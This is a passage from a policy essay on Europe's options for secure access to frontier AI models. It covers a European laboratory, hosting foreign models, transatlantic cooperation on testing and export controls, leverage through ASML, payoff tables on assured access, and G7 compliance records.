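The best argument for a European laboratory is that a foreign government could withhold any frontier model except one Europe had trained itself. Access to American models depends on decisions that changed several times in 2026. If a European model were nearly as good as the best American one, Europe would lose little by being cut off from the American one.

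A European laboratory would also train people. Lemke points out that expertise in building and judging frontier models accumulates. The laboratory's former staff could work for the AI Office, which has trouble finding evaluators.

Taxpayers would not have to bear the whole cost either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion a year later, and that it kept an estimated 85% after paying to serve its customers. A European laboratory with a competitive model could finance much of its own growth, especially if governments guaranteed some early orders.

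Catching up is the expensive part. If the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund received all €50 billion and spent it all on one laboratory's compute, the money would last a little over three years at Anthropic's present rate of spending. The laboratory would also need American chips, and Washington could refuse to license more of them. A refusal would slow work on the next model, but Europe would keep the current one. That is better than losing access to a hosted model in one evening, but Europe would still be far from fully independent despite the expense.

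### The case for running models made by others

A third group focuses on access to frontier AI. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts wrote between May and September, aims for guaranteed access, either through a European laboratory or through guarantees covering foreign models. It gives more attention to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The experts took no money from companies or governments, and industry advisers had no vote on the text.

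Enough computing capacity in Europe to run such models would support that aim, and the present plans could provide it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million on free use, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. At a yearly rate, running Claude for all its users worldwide cost about €5.3 billion. The gigafactory programme, spread over five years, comes to €6 billion a year. Its chips could therefore run a great deal of AI for hospitals, ministries and companies, even though they would leave Europe far behind in training.

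European operators would still need a model to run, and running the best American ones would require the developer's consent and perhaps an export licence from Washington. Without that permission, European sites could run only Mistral's models and open-weight ones, so the guarantee would cover good models but not the best ones.

The gigafactory tender already leans towards this third approach. Public authorities would initially take half of their computing time at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, as ready-to-use services, which can include open or commercial models hosted by the operator. But if a government suddenly lost access to its usual model, it would find little room at a site mostly rented by other customers, such as American cloud companies, unless its contract had reserved capacity in advance.

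## What cooperation can and cannot achieve, task by task

The plan to host the best American models in Europe depends on an agreement that does not exist. Since 2021 the EU and its partners have tried to agree on many other things, with uneven results, and have put most of that effort into five tasks.

| Task | What it requires | Who could refuse | Record from 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods for testing models | Shared facts, such as code and raw results | Any testing body, though it would gain little | Done |
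| Exchange of information on incidents and threats | Trust with secrets | Developers and security services | Begun, mostly by companies |
| Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Comparable assessments with legal force on both sides | The Commission and the US government | Not begun |
| Joint limits on development or export | An enforceable promise and a way to check it | Any country that makes the technology | Exports: done against Russia, partly against China. Development: only announced |
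| Assured access for allies | A promise that holds in a crisis | The US government | Only announced |

### Shared tests

The testing institutes did not need a treaty to cooperate, because none of them gained by diverging from the others. When Singapore's score for a model was more than six points below the American one, Singapore had a strong reason to find the cause, since a score distorted by its own software was useless. Small countries gain most from a common method because they would struggle to develop one alone. Developers save work if several governments accept the same test.

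Governments have found it much easier to agree on how to measure AI models than on who may examine them before release. At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders promised to deepen coordination between their AI institutes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence*. The wider international network has mostly tested open-weight models, which any member can download. When France proposed a G7 group to test advanced models, the United States stayed out.

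### Incidents and threats

Everyone who uses the same software benefits from learning about a flaw early, but whoever learns first has a temporary advantage. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that controls power grids in Ohio and Bavaria. Once the software's maker has published a fix, American officials lose little by telling German officials how attackers might use the flaw. Before then, an intelligence service might want to use it against an adversary, and every additional person who knows about it could leak it, so warning 27 governments is riskier than warning one.

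Information sharing has therefore begun mainly where companies can decide to share. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before they told the public, and members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing may pass on the flaws they find. Governments have done less. The G7 leaders made no firm commitment at Évian, and the new US channel for AI incidents is with China rather than the EU. American agencies might tell ENISA more if ENISA had its own discoveries to offer, and it could make some using its access to Mythos 5.

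### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's assessment of a model instead of repeating it. A developer that had satisfied CAISI on the risk of cyberattacks, for example, would not have to satisfy the AI Office on the same point. Most of the savings would go to American developers, but the AI Office would also gain, because it has few evaluators.

The main obstacle to mutual recognition is that the United States has few safety assessments for Europe to recognise. CAISI's tests are voluntary and partly classified, and the auditors promised in the White House accord would report to company boards. Federal law also imposes no general safety assessment that a European one could replace. The Commission would give up part of its control over the AI Act and get almost nothing in return.

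Scott's essay in *G7 France*, a collection prepared for the Évian summit, made two narrower recommendations: compatible reporting rules for high-risk AI, and mutual recognition of security in cloud services and encryption. Scott is a senior lawyer at Cisco, which would save money if one security check counted in several countries. The leaders' paragraph on frontier AI included neither idea. Even without an agreement, the AI Office could take the smaller step of accepting CAISI's results as evidence when it can see how CAISI got them, while still making the decision itself.

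### Joint limits on exports and development

The Trade and Technology Council dealt with export controls from its first meeting in September 2021 (German Marshall Fund, 2024), but the EU and the United States never coordinated against China as closely as they did against Russia. Calcara and Meyers point out that the first Trump administration decided alone to keep China several generations behind in chipmaking, and that Biden continued the policy.

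A joint limit on selling chipmaking equipment to China is less effective if one supplier stays out. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, the EU, the G7 countries, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 89% of China's imports of this equipment a decade ago and 81% in 2024, while Singapore and Malaysia gained share. Those 2024 sales were worth $38 billion, so a strict limit would cost the countries enforcing it a great deal of business. Tighter limits also give China more reason to build its own machines.

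A slowdown in AI development is so far only a proposal. It would probably need China's participation, and governments would have to check that everyone complied. In the summer of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML that one of its most advanced chipmaking machines might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring. Governments have nothing as reliable for checking how fast a laboratory is training its next model.

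### Why access is the hardest promise to keep

A country that breaks an agreement on shared tests mostly hurts itself, but a country that has promised assured access can sometimes gain by breaking its promise.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. In a situation like that of June 2026, Washington sees a reason to withhold a model, and Europe must have decided beforehand whether to rely entirely on American models or also pay for a backup. Higher numbers are better.

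| | Europe relies on American models | Europe also keeps a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Washington keeps access open | US 3, Europe 3 | US 1, Europe 2 |
| Washington withholds access | US 4, Europe −3 | US 2, Europe 0 |

If Europe relies on American models, the United States gets 3 points by keeping them available and 4 by withholding them. If Europe has a backup, American companies sell less, and the United States gets 1 point by keeping the models available and 2 by withholding them. The United States therefore withholds access in both cases. Europe can foresee this and pays for the backup, so the United States ends up with 2 points and Europe with none. If Europe could trust an American promise to keep the models available, both would get 3.

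In ordinary times there is no temptation to cut off European access, because American companies want European customers. Europeans can therefore use American models every day without a guarantee of access.

Now suppose that Europe can answer a cut-off with a measure that costs the United States 2 points and Europe 1.

| | Europe relies on American models | Europe also keeps a backup |
|---|---|---|
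| Washington keeps access open | US 3, Europe 3 | US 1, Europe 2 |
| Washington withholds access and Europe retaliates | US 2, Europe −4 | US 0, Europe −1 |

The United States is now better off keeping its promise whatever Europe has chosen, so Europe can rely on American models without anyone having to carry out the threat.

This works only if Washington believes the threat. Once Europe has lost access, retaliation costs it another point and may not bring the model back, so it might decide to do nothing. If *p* is the probability that Europe retaliates, the average American gain from withholding access is

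1 − 2*p*

Washington loses by withholding only if *p* is above one half.

The threat of retaliation can also fail because Washington is afraid of the model. If it values the security gain at 3 points instead of 1, it still gains a point overall when retaliation is certain. European pressure is therefore more likely to prevent a cut-off used as leverage in a trade dispute than one meant to stop a dangerous model. In the second case, it would help more if both sides could quickly agree on how dangerous the model was. Anthropic and the US government could not agree on that in June, and a common test might have narrowed their dispute.

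A cut-off may also hurt the United States itself, as it did in June, when American users lost both models too. If each cut-off also reduces future sales by persuading more foreign customers to look elsewhere, as Emmanuel Macron warned at Évian, a government that thinks several years ahead has a reason to keep its word without any European threat. But the trusted partners scheme that leaders were discussing at Évian, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), has not produced a published promise from Washington.

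### Dutch machines as leverage

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so it looks like Europe's best means of putting pressure on Washington. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep such machines from China. The Dutch could, for example, ask for guaranteed access to American models in return.

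Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, doubts that Europe can freely use the leverage ASML provides. ASML earned less than 1% of its revenue of more than €32 billion in Europe in 2025. A division in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines, and American law can restrict foreign products that contain American technology. The Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides on export licences, and it would be harder for the Netherlands to replace American customers and parts than for Washington to manage without Dutch consent. The Dutch restricted ASML's sales to China in 2019 and 2023, both times under American pressure.

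The Dutch government could quickly refuse export licences for ASML's machines, but chip factories in Taiwan and the United States would keep working with the machines they have. Ending repairs would hurt them sooner, but it would also hurt Europe, because those factories make the chips for European data centres. The threat is probably most useful for slowing or softening American demands on ASML, because the Dutch would only have to withhold their cooperation with those demands.

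Congress was considering such a demand in the autumn of 2026. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. If they did not, Washington would have to extend its own controls to every machine containing any American parts or software, which includes nearly everything ASML builds. The bill would stop ASML from selling advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers and from servicing those it has already delivered.

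According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), China brings in about a fifth of ASML's revenue, or more than €6 billion a year at 2025 sales. Reiners thought the bill was unlikely to pass until new revelations about smuggled Nvidia chips strengthened its supporters. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the annual defence bill, so Congress could pass it in December. The White House could still decline to enforce the toughest provisions, but a later president could enforce them.

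The bill's sponsors argue that Chinese forces could use the chips, and that American toolmakers already obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. On 30 November Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He also said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Nicolas Forissier, France's trade minister, said that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt companies such as ASML, but The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* gives no details. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister, was pleased that the Americans were willing to keep talking.

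China could retaliate against Europe if ASML stopped its repairs. Reiners expects that Beijing might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. European governments also do not share the American aim of weakening Chinese AI, which gives European customers an alternative to closed American models.

### Market access and the anti-coercion instrument

The EU could also restrict what American companies sell in Europe. This could cost them far more than a delay at ASML, but most of the legal means are slow or limited to other purposes. For instance, the Commission could not lawfully use its emergency powers under the AI Act to respond to an export order. The draft cloud law would exclude American suppliers from some public contracts, perhaps by 2030. In *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the law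 firm Steptoe sees market leverage as one aim of the Commission's sovereignty plans and expects the plans to worsen digital disputes.

The EU adopted its anti-coercion instrument in 2023 for disputes of this kind. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on services, investment, public contracts or intellectual property rights. A qualified majority of member states decides whether there is coercion, so no single country can veto the finding.

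The procedure normally gives the Commission up to four months to examine a case and the Council another eight to ten weeks to decide. The EU must then try to negotiate a solution before it imposes anything. At that pace, countermeasures would come about six months after a cut-off at the earliest. The June cut-off lasted 18 days. Threatening to start the procedure might have an effect sooner.

The June order might not have qualified as coercion, because Lutnick demanded nothing of the EU in his letter. It would be different if Washington withheld a model until the Commission dropped a case against OpenAI. The MATCH Act fits the definition better than the June order, since it threatens ASML to make the Netherlands change its export policy. But the United States would defend it as a security measure.

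Any of these responses would hurt Europeans too. Limits on American cloud services would raise costs for the hospitals and companies that use them, and tariffs would make imports more expensive. Washington could also retaliate. American officials could reasonably put the probability of European retaliation below one half, at least over a model that most European customers could replace for a few weeks.

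### How G7 members have kept their promises

If penalties are slow and expensive, Europe has to rely more on governments keeping their word. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has checked every year since 1996 whether G7 members do. It first identifies the commitments in the leaders' texts. Its *Background on Compliance Assessments* defines a commitment as a specific, public statement of intent on which the members have agreed. Volunteers then select some of these commitments and search public sources for what each member has done to meet them.

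A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts an average score *s* into a percentage:

compliance = (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100%

A commitment that half the members have fulfilled and the other half have only started therefore scores 75%, which sounds better than it is.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the leaders' 148 commitments and found average compliance of 80%. Six of the 20 were digital. The first column below is based on the scores for those six, the second on the same report, and the third on Scott's essay.

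| Member | Six digital commitments, 2025 | All 20 commitments, 2025 | 22 digital commitments over the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| Canada | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| United Kingdom | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Germany | 92% | 78% | 76% |
| Italy | 92% | 78% | 51% |
| France | 92% | 73% | 76% |
| United States | 83% | 73% | 76% |
| Japan | 75% | 65% | 71% |

The average for the six digital commitments is 91%, and *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) calls the G7 a proven performer on AI. But none of the six commitments is about AI safety or access to models. They include helping small businesses adopt AI, using AI in energy systems and investing in quantum technology. Each government had its own reasons for doing all of these and could act without waiting for the others.

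The previous year's record is similar. The AI commitment in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was about AI at work. The group gave every member full marks on a promise to build resilient supply chains and safeguard critical technology. The year it assessed included January 2025, when Washington issued the chip rule that put EU countries in different classes. A government can therefore get full marks for protecting technology without agreeing with its allies on how to do it.

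*G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott) counts 332 commitments on digital subjects since the G7 began, including a record 70 in 2025. Researchers have assessed only 22 of them, or about 7%. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the leaders added 182 commitments on all subjects at Évian.

The scores suggest that the United States usually keeps its G7 promises, though less reliably than the EU, Canada or the United Kingdom. They are weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise of access in a crisis, because it has never made such a promise in the G7. The Kananaskis assessment also ended on 1 June 2026, eleven days before the order to Anthropic.

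### Three proposals from 2026

Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines which joint projects would serve US interests in four possible futures. The futures differ in whether general or specialised AI earns most of the money and in how open the best models are. She finds two projects worthwhile in all four: compatible testing and standards, and a more resilient supply of chipmaking machines.

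Three other projects should depend on how the market develops. Giambertoni would watch the gap between closed and open models and the difference in profit margins between general and specialised AI companies. If open models nearly caught up with closed ones, for instance, a promise of access to closed models would be worth less. That had not happened by the end of November 2026.

Giambertoni supports limits on ASML's sales to China but warns that they reduce the money available for research that American hardware also depends on. She considers European worries about dependence legitimate. She also argues that the compliance burden usually blamed on the AI Act comes from the combined effect of data protection law, industry-specific rules and national policies.

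In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Bosticco (2026) also appeals to American interests. He describes Europe as a large market and a co-producer of American technology, and argues that the United States can beat China only if it gives allies a stake in building the future instead of exploiting their dependence.

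In *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, a paper from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, Blockmans (2026) recommends that the EU pursue "selective technological sovereignty", which means reducing its critical dependencies and cooperating on the rest. He thinks the EU and the United States could work together on AI safety, chip supply chains, cybersecurity, research and trusted digital infrastructure without having the same laws. He thinks the EU has considerable leverage through its market, public contracts, investment screening and export controls, but that using it could raise costs for European businesses and invite coercion. He also worries that overzealous enforcement of the AI Act might provoke retaliation.

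In the payoff example, Bosticco would increase what Washington gains by keeping its promise, while Blockmans would also prepare ways to increase what it loses by breaking it. Bosticco's approach is less of a burden on Europe if American officials accept the argument, but they did not consult Europe in June, so Blockmans has a reason to want both. Giambertoni avoids much of the problem by starting with testing, which hardly requires a promise, but her plan gives European customers less protection against another order.

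The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* suggests an even less contentious field, AI for public purposes such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting. The EU and the United States signed an arrangement on such research in 2023. Hospitals on both sides could use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model. Hospitals keep their records, but safeguards are still necessary because someone might identify patients by combining data. Such projects would do little for access to frontier models, but either government could leave them without endangering the other.

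### Partners other than the United States

The EU could also work more with countries that have the same problem. Doing without American technology altogether would be extremely expensive. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* says European technological sovereignty could cost upwards of €4 trillion and that most substitutes available at scale in the short term would be Chinese.

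*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), covers European cooperation on AI with twelve partners, including the United States and China. The EU has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and a Trade and Technology Council with India. Its Trade and Technology Council with the United States is no longer active, but the Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington.

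These partners already supply some of what Europe lacks. Japanese and Canadian investors are the largest foreign funders of new AI data centres in Europe after American investors. The EU's public supercomputers use Japanese as well as American systems, and Taiwan's Foxconn assembles AI servers in Czechia. But nearly every project in the survey uses Nvidia hardware. A Canadian-owned data centre with American chips is less exposed to an order to stop its service, but Washington could still refuse to license the chips for its expansion.

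None of the partners can supply models to replace the best American ones. The European Council on Foreign Relations found that one of the 64 best language models was European and the rest were American or Chinese. Blablová and colleagues conclude that foreign partnerships should complement Europe's own capabilities but cannot replace them. They also warn that some European research and components go into Chinese and Israeli systems that may have military or surveillance uses, so adding partners can add risks.

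Europe could achieve a good deal without Washington in testing models and exchanging incident reports. Britain has more experience with frontier models than any EU body, and Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore have institutes that already test models with the AI Office. If they all shared what they learned from released models, each would need fewer evaluators.

A group could also bargain for access. The Netherlands supplied 21% of China's imports of chipmaking machines in 2024 and Japan 30%, so Washington needs both for its controls to work. The MATCH Act would give them the same 150 days, and together they might obtain better terms than either could alone. But each is tempted to settle separately, as in the payoff table. If Japan settled with Washington early, it might protect its own companies and leave ASML to face the American rule alone. Britain has already recovered its position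 separately, when the White House restored UK AISI's early access to models in October 2026.
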